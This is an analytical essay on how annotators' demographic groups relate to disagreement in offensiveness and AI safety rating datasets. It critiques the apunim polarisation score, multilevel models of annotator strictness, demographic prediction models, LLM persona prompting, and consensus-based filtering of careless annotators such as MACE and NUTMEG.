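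If a group's members agree with one another on items that divide everyone else, P_group is lower than P_random and apunim is negative. But the paper interprets the signs the opposite way, with a positive score indicating that the group disagrees with others while being less polarised internally than random groups, and a negative score indicating that its members disagree among themselves. apunim's documentation likewise associates positive scores with polarisation "due to group differences".

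An example in apunim's *Usage Examples* supports the formula. Six annotators rate two comments:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Comment 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 5 |

The groups are cleanly split, and nDFU within each group is 0. Averaged over the 20 ways to choose three of the six annotators, nDFU is 0.75 for comment 1 and 0.55 for comment 2. P_random is therefore about 0.65, and the formula gives −0.65/0.35, or about −1.86. The library, which uses a random sample of groups, returns −1.35 for group A and −1.78 for group B. Both scores are negative, although under the published interpretation a split between groups should make them positive.

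This does not fully settle what the signs in the published results mean. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used version 1.0.2 of the library, and its download page, *Apunim*, lists version 1.0.6, so the calculation may have changed. Until someone checks the code behind the results, readers cannot safely infer from a sign whether a group was united or divided.

Even with the sign settled, apunim would share a weakness of the group association index. It uses only the answers within a group, so it cannot separate a distinctive view from unusually consistent answers.

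### How stable are the scores?

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that gender and race consistently explain polarisation. Their scores are less consistent than that:

| Group | Dataset | apunim | Annotations | Significant at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | DICES-350 | −0.04 | 9,077 | Yes |
| African American | DICES-990 | 0.09 | 5,810 | Yes |
| Black | Kumar | 0.21 | 356 | Yes |
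| White | Sap | 0.00 | 1,896 | No |
| Women | DICES-350 | 0.02 | 19,406 | No |
| Women | DICES-990 | −0.02 | 33,471 | Yes |
| Women | Kumar | −0.04 | 2,070 | No |
| Women | Sap | −0.24 | 877 | Yes |
| Transgender | Kumar | 0.53 | 31 | Yes |

The score for African American annotators has opposite signs in the two parts of DICES, even though the analysis used the same question about bias in both. Whichever way the sign is interpreted, these annotators were more united than random groups in one part and more divided in the other. The two parts used different conversations and annotators, so both results may be real, but they do not show a consistent effect of race. Gender is significant in only two of the four datasets.

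The highest score in the table, for transgender annotators, is based on the least evidence. Because nDFU needs at least three people from a group on each comment, the group's 31 annotations can cover at most ten comments. With exactly three annotators, nDFU can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one changed answer can shift the score a lot.

Some scores changed greatly between versions of the paper. For the Sap dataset, an earlier version gave 0.14 for White annotators and −0.30 for Black annotators, both significant. The newer version gives a score of nearly 0 for White annotators and no score for Black annotators. The newer tables also seem to contain a copying error, because three groups in DICES-990, including Generation X and older, have exactly the same scores and numbers of annotations as in DICES-350.

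The results for religion in the Kumar dataset form a more regular pattern. The score rises from −0.11 for annotators who considered religion unimportant to −0.07 for "not very" important, 0.02 for "somewhat" and 0.06 for "very". Only the first score is significant on its own, but the steady rise makes a real relationship more plausible. The formula implies that very religious annotators were slightly more divided than random groups, and that those who considered religion unimportant were more united. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead infer that very religious annotators agree with one another and disagree with everyone else.

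None of these scores can show that gender, race or religion caused the disagreement, although Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos write that gender and race "significantly impact annotation". They compared people who already differed in many ways, and they tested each attribute separately. If men in a pool are more conservative than women, a split over politics will look like a split over gender.

In *Social or Individual Disagreement?* (2023), Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues had 76 psychology students judge 210 Spanish-language jokes about women, and measured the students' hostility towards feminism. Right-wing students were more hostile than centrist ones. Once the model included political views, men were not clearly more hostile than women (a difference of 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.24 to 0.95). Only 18 of the students were men, so gender may still matter, but an analysis that ignored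 politics could easily have overstated the effect of gender.

### How many annotators does an item need?

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos drew repeated samples of different sizes from each item's annotators and measured how much the polarisation estimates varied. The variation fell quickly at first and flattened after about 20 annotators, so they conclude that an item needs no more than 20.

This conclusion depends entirely on DICES, because the other two datasets have no more than about six annotators per item. Most DICES conversations were not polarised, and a question with three possible answers needs fewer annotators than a five-point scale to show the pattern of answers clearly. More divisive material may need more than 20 annotators. The flattening shows that more annotators from the same pool would change the estimate little, but it doesn't show that the pool includes the right people.

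Chulvi and colleagues arrived at a lower number. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size from 3 to 45 students, and found that the spread of agreement scores narrowed quickly only up to about 12 students. They also sorted the students into four types, according to their attitudes to feminism and how readily they recognised sexism in the jokes. Samples of 10 to 12 usually reproduced the mix of types fairly well. But all the students were in the first year of the same degree and 76 per cent were women, so a more varied pool would probably need larger samples.

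Chulvi and colleagues also found that agreement stayed stable as they added individuals, and they take this as evidence that disagreement is social. That conclusion does not follow, because average agreement between pairs would stay the same as more randomly chosen annotators joined, even if all of them answered at random.

Twenty annotators per item may also be too few to study a minority. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the pool and annotators are drawn at random, 21 per cent of items will have fewer than three annotators from that group, too few to calculate nDFU. For a group that makes up 10 per cent, the figure is 68 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether a particular group is united has to recruit enough of its members for each item, whatever the total number of annotators.

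Doing this for a whole dataset would be expensive. Pavlopoulos and Likas suggest finding the topics on which under-represented annotators differ from others, then adding annotators, perhaps from those groups, for posts on these topics. The money then goes where a minority view is most likely to be missing. But if the first round has only five annotators per item, many of the high nDFU scores will be due to chance, so the developer should use the new annotations to test whether each split is real instead of adding them to the old ones.

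## How much of the variation does group membership account for?

Two groups can have different average ratings even when most of the disagreement is between people in the same group. A multilevel model separates the strictness that members of a group share from the strictness particular to each member. Across eight safety datasets, demographic groups accounted for about 5% of the differences in strictness between annotators, and so for an even smaller share of all the variation in ratings. The gap between groups can still be noticeable when the share is this small, and the share doesn't capture differences that change direction between items, such as when one group is stricter than another on some items and more lenient on others.

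### The multilevel model

The simplest version divides the rating that annotator i gives item j into five parts:

rating(i, j) = μ + β(g) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j)

Here μ is the overall mean and β(g) is the effect of belonging to group g. A model with several attributes, such as gender and age, has one group effect for each. The annotator baseline, u(i), is how much stricter or more lenient a person is than the rest of their group. The item baseline, v(j), is how far an item's ratings are above or below the average item's. The residual, e(i, j), is what remains, including slips and one person's particular reaction to one item.

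Suppose the mean offensiveness rating is 2.0 and women rate comments 0.1 higher. One woman, who is 0.6 stricter than other women, reads a comment that people rate 1.5 points above average. The model predicts 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 4.2. If she rates the comment 4, the residual is −0.2.

The model also estimates how much each part varies. The spread of the annotator baselines is the between-annotator variance, and the items and residuals have variances of their own. These three variances and the variation due to groups make up the total.

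### Fifty ratings from one person

Leaving out the annotator baseline makes evidence about groups look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten men and ten women rate 50 comments each. One woman is two points stricter than everyone else on every comment, which raises the women's average by 0.2.

A model with annotator baselines attributes the 50 high ratings to one unusual woman out of ten. A model without baselines treats those 50, out of 500 ratings from women, as independent evidence that women are stricter. If ratings otherwise vary by about one point, the gap of 0.2 is nearly three times its standard error in the model without baselines, which would normally count as significant. In the model with baselines, the gap is about equal to its standard error, which is no evidence of a group difference.

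When everyone contributes m ratings, the omission makes the standard errors of group effects too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the between-annotator share of the variation that remains after the model has accounted for items. With 50 ratings per person, the factor is 2.4 even if ρ is only 0.1.

### POPQUORN with and without annotator baselines

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, presented POPQUORN, a dataset of four language tasks whose annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. In the offensiveness task, 262 annotators each rated about 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. The 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each.

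Pei and Jurgens modelled ratings of how offensive comments were, with a baseline for each comment but none for each annotator. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher, White annotators 0.10 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 lower. Non-binary annotators rated them 0.24 points lower than men did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 higher than the youngest group did. All these differences were significant, but the difference between women and men was not. In a second task, rating the politeness of emails, annotators with a graduate degree gave ratings 0.14 points lower than those with only a high school education. Pei and Jurgens concluded that background plays a significant role in annotators' judgements, and warned that a classifier trained on White annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive Black and Asian people find a comment.

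In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) refitted the offensiveness model with and without annotator baselines. The table gives some of the effects, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Item baselines only | p | Item and annotator baselines | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | 0.183 (0.045) | < 0.001 | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.406 (0.078) | < 0.001 | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
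| White and Asian annotators | −0.105 (0.038) | 0.005 | −0.099 (0.135) | 0.46 |
| Non-binary annotators and men | −0.235 (0.060) | < 0.001 | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |
| Women and men | −0.021 (0.020) | 0.30 | −0.015 (0.072) | 0.84 |

The estimates barely moved, but the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large and no effect remained significant. By the formula above, this means ρ is about 0.24, so roughly a quarter of the variation left after accounting for items was between annotators. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

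This does not show that the groups have the same views. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both zero and a gap of half a point. The table also compares every racial group with Asian annotators, a small group in a sample that matches the US population, so it does not test the 0.29-point gap between Black and White annotators. If about 6 per cent of the annotators were Asian and 75 per cent White, the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.10 for that gap, which would then probably be significant even with annotator baselines.

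Maurer and colleagues' main analysis compared other racial groups with White annotators and found no main effect of any annotator characteristic in POPQUORN. But the model estimated 455 effects at once, using a Bayesian method that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect only if its 90 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 90 per cent probability under the model, excluded zero. They call this approach quite conservative, and it could easily miss a real gap of 0.29 points.

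Another of Pei and Jurgens's conclusions needs a similar correction. They took their comments from an earlier dataset, Ruddit, and compared its offensiveness scores with each group's average ratings. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, so they infer that Ruddit's annotators were probably mostly White. But an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it usually correlates better with other measures. In a sample that matches the US population, a typical comment would have six or seven White annotators and one Black annotator. Given POPQUORN's overall agreement (an alpha of 0.29), that difference in numbers would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42 even if Black and White annotators had identical views.

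### Eight safety datasets

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) applied multilevel models with annotator baselines to eight datasets. They started with a model without group effects, then added either demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or the annotator's cultural zone, and tested whether the model fitted the ratings better.

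A cultural zone is a set of countries with similar values and history. The zones come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

If groups differ in strictness, adding group membership to the model reduces the between-annotator variance, because membership explains some of the differences in strictness between individuals. The table shows how large these reductions are.

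| Dataset | Annotators (rounded) | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE (generated images) | 640 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames (stereotypes in generated images) | 380 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| PRISM (chatbot conversations) | 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 (chatbot conversations) | 120 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | 510 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
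| D3 (offensive comments) | 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate (toxic posts) | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity (harmful topics) | 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

Demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and cultural zones did so in a different set of six. The averages cover all eight, including those with no significant improvement. Statistical significance is not a reliable indicator of the size of the reduction here. D3, with 4,300 annotators, has a significant reduction of less than 1 per cent, while the largest demographic reduction, in NLPositionality, is not significant.

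The largest reduction from cultural zones, in CulturalFrames, is the least trustworthy. Annotators from each culture rated a different set of images, so a difference between cultures may be a difference between images. Without that dataset, the average for cultural zones falls to 3.2 per cent. PRISM has a related problem, because people rated their own conversations with a chatbot. A group with lower ratings may have been stricter, or it may have had worse conversations.

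Culture accounted for some variation that demographics did not. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zones to a model that already contained demographics, the fit improved in six datasets and the between-annotator variance fell by another 4.64 per cent on average. Together, demographics and cultural zones accounted for about a tenth of that variance. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because all its annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and the demographics already included their ethnicity.

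### What a twentieth of the variance means

The 5 per cent is a share of the between-annotator variance only. Ratings also vary because some items are worse than others, and some of the variation is residual. If between-annotator variance were 30 per cent of the total, demographics would account for 5 per cent of that, or 1.5 per cent of all the variation in ratings.

A group difference that accounts for 1.5% of the variance can be larger than that figure suggests, because variance is measured in squared units. If the average ratings of two equal-sized groups differ by d, each average lies d/2 from the overall mean, and the difference contributes (d/2)² to the variance. Setting (d/2)² to 0.015 of the total variance gives d = 0.245 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2.

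The two groups would still overlap heavily. A randomly chosen member of the stricter group would be stricter than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 63 per cent of the time, so someone's group would be a poor predictor of how strict that person is.

A share of variance is also easy to miscalculate. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) report that demographic factors account for 8 per cent of the variance in annotators' labels of 6,920 tweets as sexist or not. But elsewhere in the paper they attribute the 8 per cent to demographics and residual error together, and their figures suggest that none of it comes from demographics.

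Mohammadi and colleagues use the yes-or-no version of the multilevel model, which assumes that each answer depends on whether a value on an underlying scale passes a cut-off. The residual variance on this scale is fixed by convention at about 3.29. They estimate variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. The residual is therefore 3.29 out of a total of 42.85, or 7.7 per cent, which matches the reported 8 per cent. Annotators account for another 13 per cent, and demographics could explain only part of that.

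In this study, a model without baselines showed that women were slightly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist, a difference that was highly statistically significant. Adding baselines for tweets and annotators made that effect non-significant, but some others remained. Annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist that annotators in Europe had, and Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds that White annotators had. So adding baselines does not always remove group differences, even though it removed all the significant ones in the POPQUORN comparison.

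### Differences that cancel out

The group effect β measures only a group's average strictness, so it misses differences that cancel out across items. If women rate insults aimed at women one point higher than men do, and rate an equal number of comments with ordinary swearing one point lower, the effect of gender is zero. Adding gender to the model would not reduce the between-annotator variance either. The disagreement would remain in the residual, along with slips and inattention.

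A model can detect such a pattern only if it includes an interaction, a term that lets the group effect depend on a feature of the item:

γ × (group) × (feature of the item)

In this example, one interaction would be that women's ratings rise more than men's when a comment insults women. Saakyan and colleagues did not include interactions between groups and item features, so their 5 per cent covers only strictness. It does not measure how often groups disagree over particular items, which they examined separately.

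Maurer and colleagues looked for interactions between annotator characteristics and features of the text in four datasets of harmful language. They used up to 19 characteristics and more than 300 text features, such as the share of hateful words. In POPQUORN, seven effects remained, of which five involved the text alone and two were interactions. Older annotators' ratings rose more steeply with the share of hateful words than younger annotators' did, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people.

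In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media comments, 15 effects survived, and again none was an annotator characteristic on its own. One was an interaction between age and politics. Older annotators gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. Averaging over politics would largely hide both patterns.

Another surviving interaction in that corpus was probably spurious. Hindu annotators seemed to give lower ratings to comments with many misspellings, slang words and non-Latin characters. When Maurer and colleagues inspected the data, they found that these comments happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to mark them as not hateful. A search through hundreds of possible interactions will turn up some spurious ones, so those that survive need to be tested on new annotations.

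Maurer and colleagues ran a partial test with D3. They randomly divided its annotators into two halves, whose members had rated the same comments, and fitted a separate model to each. About 40 per cent of the surviving effects were interactions between annotator characteristics and particular kinds of words. In one, women appeared to give higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. Roughly half of all the surviving effects appeared in both halves. The others, such as an interaction between living in Egypt and the number of abusive words, survived in only one.

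Maurer and colleagues interpret the half of the effects that appeared in only one model as a sign of variation within groups. Limited data could produce the same result. If every effect were real but each model had only a two-in-three chance of detecting it, half of the effects found at least once would appear in both models. However, the two halves of the annotators came from one recruitment effort and rated the same comments, so even an effect that appeared in both halves may not hold for other annotators or comments.

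### Does knowing the group improve predictions?

If group membership accounts for much of the variation, it should help a model predict people's annotations. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people, taken from those Kumar and colleagues had collected. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. If White annotators are more likely on average to call a certain dialect toxic, a particular White annotator still may not.

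Orlikowski and colleagues compared three models. In the first, all annotators shared one language model, but each had a separate final layer trained on that person's annotations. The second added a layer for each demographic group, shared by its members. The third had the same extra layers, but with annotators shuffled among the groups. Comparing the second and third models shows whether any improvement comes from the demographic information or just from making the model larger.

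Models with layers for annotators' real groups did no better than models with layers for shuffled groups. For women's annotations, the F1 score was 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. None of the differences between versions was significant for any gender, age, education or sexual orientation group.

However, the models already had about 17 annotations by each person to learn from, so they could estimate the person's total strictness, β(g) + u(i) in the multilevel model, without separating out the part shared with a group. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little when a model has already learned from a person's annotations, but not how much they would help with someone whose annotations it has never seen.

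Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested predictions for annotators the model had not seen in training. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people in the United States, and trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's annotations. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

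On all five tasks, demographics improved predictions of how annotators in the training data would label new texts. The annotators' identification numbers improved these predictions much more, and adding demographics to the numbers made no substantial difference. For annotators not in the training data, demographics improved predictions only negligibly over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why demographics had helped with familiar annotators. The improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Demographics gave no consistent improvement for people with common combinations.

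A more specialised model seems to make better use of demographics. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a network with several sub-networks, or "experts", and a gate that selects two or three of them for each prediction. The selection depends on the text and on the annotator's identity and demographics, so people from similar groups can share experts.

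On the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, this model had lower errors for every demographic group than the other models tested. It also did best for most groups on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. But it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, which Xu and colleagues found that demographics predicted only weakly.

These results do not show how much the demographics contributed. The model also learns about each annotator individually, and 92 per cent of the annotators in the offensiveness test had appeared in its training data. Only 40 per cent had in the toxicity test, so that result is better evidence that the model works for new annotators. But the models it was compared with differ from it in several ways besides their use of demographics. A version with shuffled groups, like the control in the 2023 experiment, would show how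 much of the advantage comes from real groups.

### When a model exaggerates a group's views

Some developers skip the training and ask a language model to answer as a member of a group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, mostly from POPQUORN. They measured whether adding a demographic profile to the prompt brought a model's spread of answers closer to the actual group's.

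For models trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles of White annotators and of men brought the models slightly closer to those groups' answers, while profiles of Black annotators and of women moved them further away. The losses were largest for offensiveness. Larger models did not respond to profiles any better than smaller ones.

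The table shows why, with figures converted to points on the five-point scale. A faithful model would shift its ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from the average of all annotators.

| Group and task | Actual difference from the average | Shift in instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

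The models exaggerated a difference for Black annotators, produced one for women that did not exist, and reversed one for Asian annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves a model towards a stereotype of the group. Across the three tasks, no racial or gender group actually differed from the average by more than 0.21 points, so even a modest adjustment for a group can easily overshoot.

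### Why the findings are compatible

A dataset can show significant differences between groups even when group membership accounts for a small share of the variance and is almost useless for prediction. In the earlier example, between-annotator variance is 30 per cent of the total, and demographics account for a twentieth of that 30 per cent. We can assume that items account for another 40 per cent of the total and the residual for the remaining 30.

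A model given people's average rating of an item, but no information about the annotator, would have a typical error of 0.775 standard deviations. Adding the annotator's group would reduce this to 0.765, or by about 1 per cent. Adding the annotator's own strictness instead would reduce it to 0.55, or by 29 per cent. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when identification numbers improved predictions greatly but demographics hardly improved them for new annotators. A better language model could not overcome the limit on how much group membership reveals about strictness, although it might learn more about how groups react to particular items.

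If everyone rates 50 items, a study needs about 76 annotators in each of two equal groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same gap between groups, a quarter of a standard deviation. Asking each person to rate 500 items would lower that number only to 75, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from which people happened to take part. POPQUORN's offensiveness task had 262 annotators, but probably only about 30 of them were Black and fewer were Asian, so it could easily miss a gap of this size between those two groups.

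A gap between groups that hardly helps to predict one person's rating can still change an aggregated label. With a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other would call a borderline comment offensive. If a single annotator labels the comment, the choice of group changes the chance of an "offensive" label by 10 percentage points. If 25 people from the same group decide by majority vote, the chance is about 69 per cent with the first group and 31 per cent with the second, a difference of 38 points. The vote averages out differences between individuals, so the difference between the groups has much more influence on the label.

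## How can a real difference of view be told from careless work?

An annotator who often disagrees with everyone else may hold an unusual view or may be clicking without reading. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label an annotator reports and their own internal judgement. Nobody can observe that judgement, so developers usually compare annotators with one another, which makes careful people from a minority look careless. Developers can get better evidence by checking whether annotators agree with others in their own group, whether they give the same answer when shown the same item again, what reasons they give and how fast they work, although each of these checks can also mislead.

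### Scoring annotators by consensus

A developer could easily use the correct labels to find careless annotators, or use knowledge of whom to trust to find the correct labels, but may have neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating both from patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each observer gives each answer for each true label. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to observers who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

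Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a similar model for crowdwork. MACE assumes that annotations arise like this:

1. Each item has one true label.
2. On each item, an annotator either tries or doesn't. The probability of trying is that person's competence.
3. An annotator who tries always gives the true label.
4. An annotator who doesn't try answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option.

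MACE estimates the annotator competences and habits that make the observed annotations most probable. It assumes that annotators who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is not true of real crowdworkers, but the assumption keeps the model simple. On three language tasks with expert answers, MACE's competence scores correlated with annotators' accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other annotators.

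Those tasks included identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, a question an expert can reasonably settle. But if the question is whether a comment is offensive, MACE will usually treat the consensus as the true label and other views as a lack of effort.

### Three annotators with the same score

Suppose two groups answer yes-or-no questions and differ on 30 per cent of the items. The members of the larger group all agree with each other, so their answers become the consensus. A perfectly careful annotator from the smaller group matches that consensus on the other 70 per cent.

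An annotator from the majority who tosses a coin on 60 per cent of the items also matches the consensus on 70 per cent, because they match on the 40 per cent they read and on half of the 60 per cent they guess. An annotator who clicks "no" every time gets the same score if the consensus is "no" on 70 per cent of the items.

| Annotator | Matches the consensus | Matches another annotator of the same kind | Matches own answer when asked again |
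|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, from the minority | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| From the majority, guesses on 60% of items | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Always answers "no" | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The 58 per cent is the 16 per cent of items that both guessers read (0.4 × 0.4) plus half of the remaining 84 per cent. More generally, if the groups differ on a share d of the items, a careful minority annotator scores the same as a majority annotator who guesses on a share 2d. At d = 0.5, the careful minority annotator scores no better than someone who guesses on every item.

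Dawid and Skene's method and MACE can both identify the person who always clicks "no", because that person's answer is the same whether the consensus is "yes" or "no". But if the minority disagrees with the consensus equally often in both directions, a model that treats the consensus as true will give the careful minority annotator and the guesser the same competence, about 0.4.

A low score also reduces an annotator's influence. If errors in both directions are equally likely, Dawid and Skene's method in effect weights each vote on a yes-or-no item by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's estimated accuracy. The weight is 2.94 for an accuracy of 95 per cent and 0.85 for 70 per cent. Suppose three minority annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 70 per cent, disagree with one majority annotator at 95 per cent. They would win a majority vote by three to one but lose the weighted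 vote by 2.54 to 2.94.

Hovy and colleagues point out that deleting the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises the agreement score, whatever the quality of that person's work, and that there is no natural point to stop before only one annotator is left. MACE only reduces annotators' weight, but developers also use its scores to exclude people entirely. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that Pei and Jurgens did this when they built POPQUORN. Any group differences in that dataset are therefore between people who had passed a test based on consensus, and may be smaller as a result.

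### NUTMEG: one correct answer per group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, kept most of MACE but dropped the assumption that everyone shares one true label. Their model assumes the following:

1. Each group has its own true label for each item, and before the model sees any annotations, all labels are equally likely.
2. On each item, an annotator answers honestly with a probability that is particular to that person.
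3. An honest annotator gives the label of their own group.
4. Otherwise, the annotator answers from habit, regardless of the item.

NUTMEG uses the annotations and each annotator's group to estimate the groups' labels and each annotator's honesty rate. With enough annotations, the careful minority annotator in the example would now score close to 1, while the guesser would stay at about 0.4. If nobody from a group has annotated an item, NUTMEG can estimate that group's label by averaging its estimates for the group on items where the other groups gave the same labels.

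Since real annotators' internal judgements are unknown, Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated annotators. They created 150, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with two possible labels and five annotations each. They varied the share of items the groups disagreed on, from none to all, and the average rate of careless answers, from 0 to 25 per cent. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, MACE and Dawid and Skene's method still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups.

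NUTMEG's honesty rates correlated with the simulated annotators' true rates at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference in these correlations between the majority and the minority. The scores could still be unfair to the minority, because lowering every minority annotator's score by the same amount would not change the correlation within that group.

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority, and its accuracy there fell by 4.2 per cent on average as careless answers rose to 25 per cent. In this pool, only 26 per cent of items would have two or more minority annotators if five were drawn at random. On the rest, the model would have at most one minority answer, which could be honest or careless. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG also overestimated how often they did, so a developer using it could find a difference that hardly exists.

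In another simulation, the groups differed on 20 per cent of items and 10 per cent of answers were careless. When the minority made up 30 per cent of annotators and each item had five annotations, NUTMEG got 92 per cent of the minority's labels right. With a minority of 10 per cent, it would have needed more than 15 annotations per item to do as well. Five annotations in the first case and 15 in the second both include an average of 1.5 from the minority, so adding annotators helps the minority mainly if they belong to it. Copying the majority's labels would already be right 80 per cent of the time, so NUTMEG's 92 per cent is a gain of only 12 percentage points.

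The results on real data are mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained language models on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings, then compared the predictions with each group's answers, using annotators who had supplied no training data. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted these answers better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or the individual annotations. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another, which Ivey and colleagues take as a sign that the groups did not differ systematically.

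Part of NUTMEG's advantage on politeness could come from its models having a separate output for each group, while the models trained on majority and MACE labels had one output for everyone. The result therefore does not show that NUTMEG removed carelessness in particular.

### Honest disagreement inside a group

The simulated annotators fit NUTMEG's central assumption, that all honest members of a group give the same answer. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more. If 70 per cent of women sincerely find a comment offensive and 30 per cent sincerely do not, NUTMEG would probably take "offensive" as the women's label and treat the other women as not having answered honestly. If the same women disagree with the majority on 30 per cent of the items, they will get honesty rates of about 0.4, which is the penalty that MACE imposed on the minority.

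This is a serious weakness if the groups are demographic. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics account for little of the difference in strictness between annotators, so much of the sincere variation is within groups, where NUTMEG counts it as carelessness.

Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group annotators by how they answer, although they have not tested this. Grouping this way could produce the opposite error, because people who always click "no" agree perfectly with one another and might end up in a group of their own with high honesty rates.

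### What careless annotators do

Fleisig and colleagues wanted to test how well consensus scores detect real careless annotators, so they needed datasets that still included the people whom the creators had flagged as spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. These were DICES-350, with 19 of its 123 annotators flagged, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, with 40 flagged. The researchers ranked everyone by MACE competence, by average Cohen's kappa and by a CrowdTruth score, which grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work, then removed people starting with the lowest-ranked.

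On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than this baseline only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, and they were most accurate at 2 to 4 per cent. With heavier filtering, the average labels moved away from those of the unflagged annotators, and the remaining answers generally became less varied. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent.

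Most flagged annotators had much the same scores as everyone else. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which can produce high agreement on a subjective task. In DICES-350, someone who always answered "safe" would match another annotator's verdict about 60 per cent of the time. Two ordinary annotators match about 57 per cent of the time, an estimate based on the shares of each answer and an alpha of about 0.17. A filter based on raw agreement could therefore keep an annotator who never read the conversations and remove one who read them and disagreed with the others.

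In simulations, MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa were all good at finding people who answered at random. NUTMEG's simulated spammers also answered at random, so it may perform worse with real spammers.

### The 19 annotators missing from DICES-350

Fleisig and colleagues warn that a "spammer" flag is someone's judgement and may be wrong. The grounds for removing annotators from DICES-350 included working suspiciously fast and giving identical ratings throughout. To judge speed, Aroyo and colleagues took the median time per conversation, 120 seconds, and calculated how often each person needed less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. They give no cut-off, and say they combined these times with other behaviour to find outliers qualitatively.

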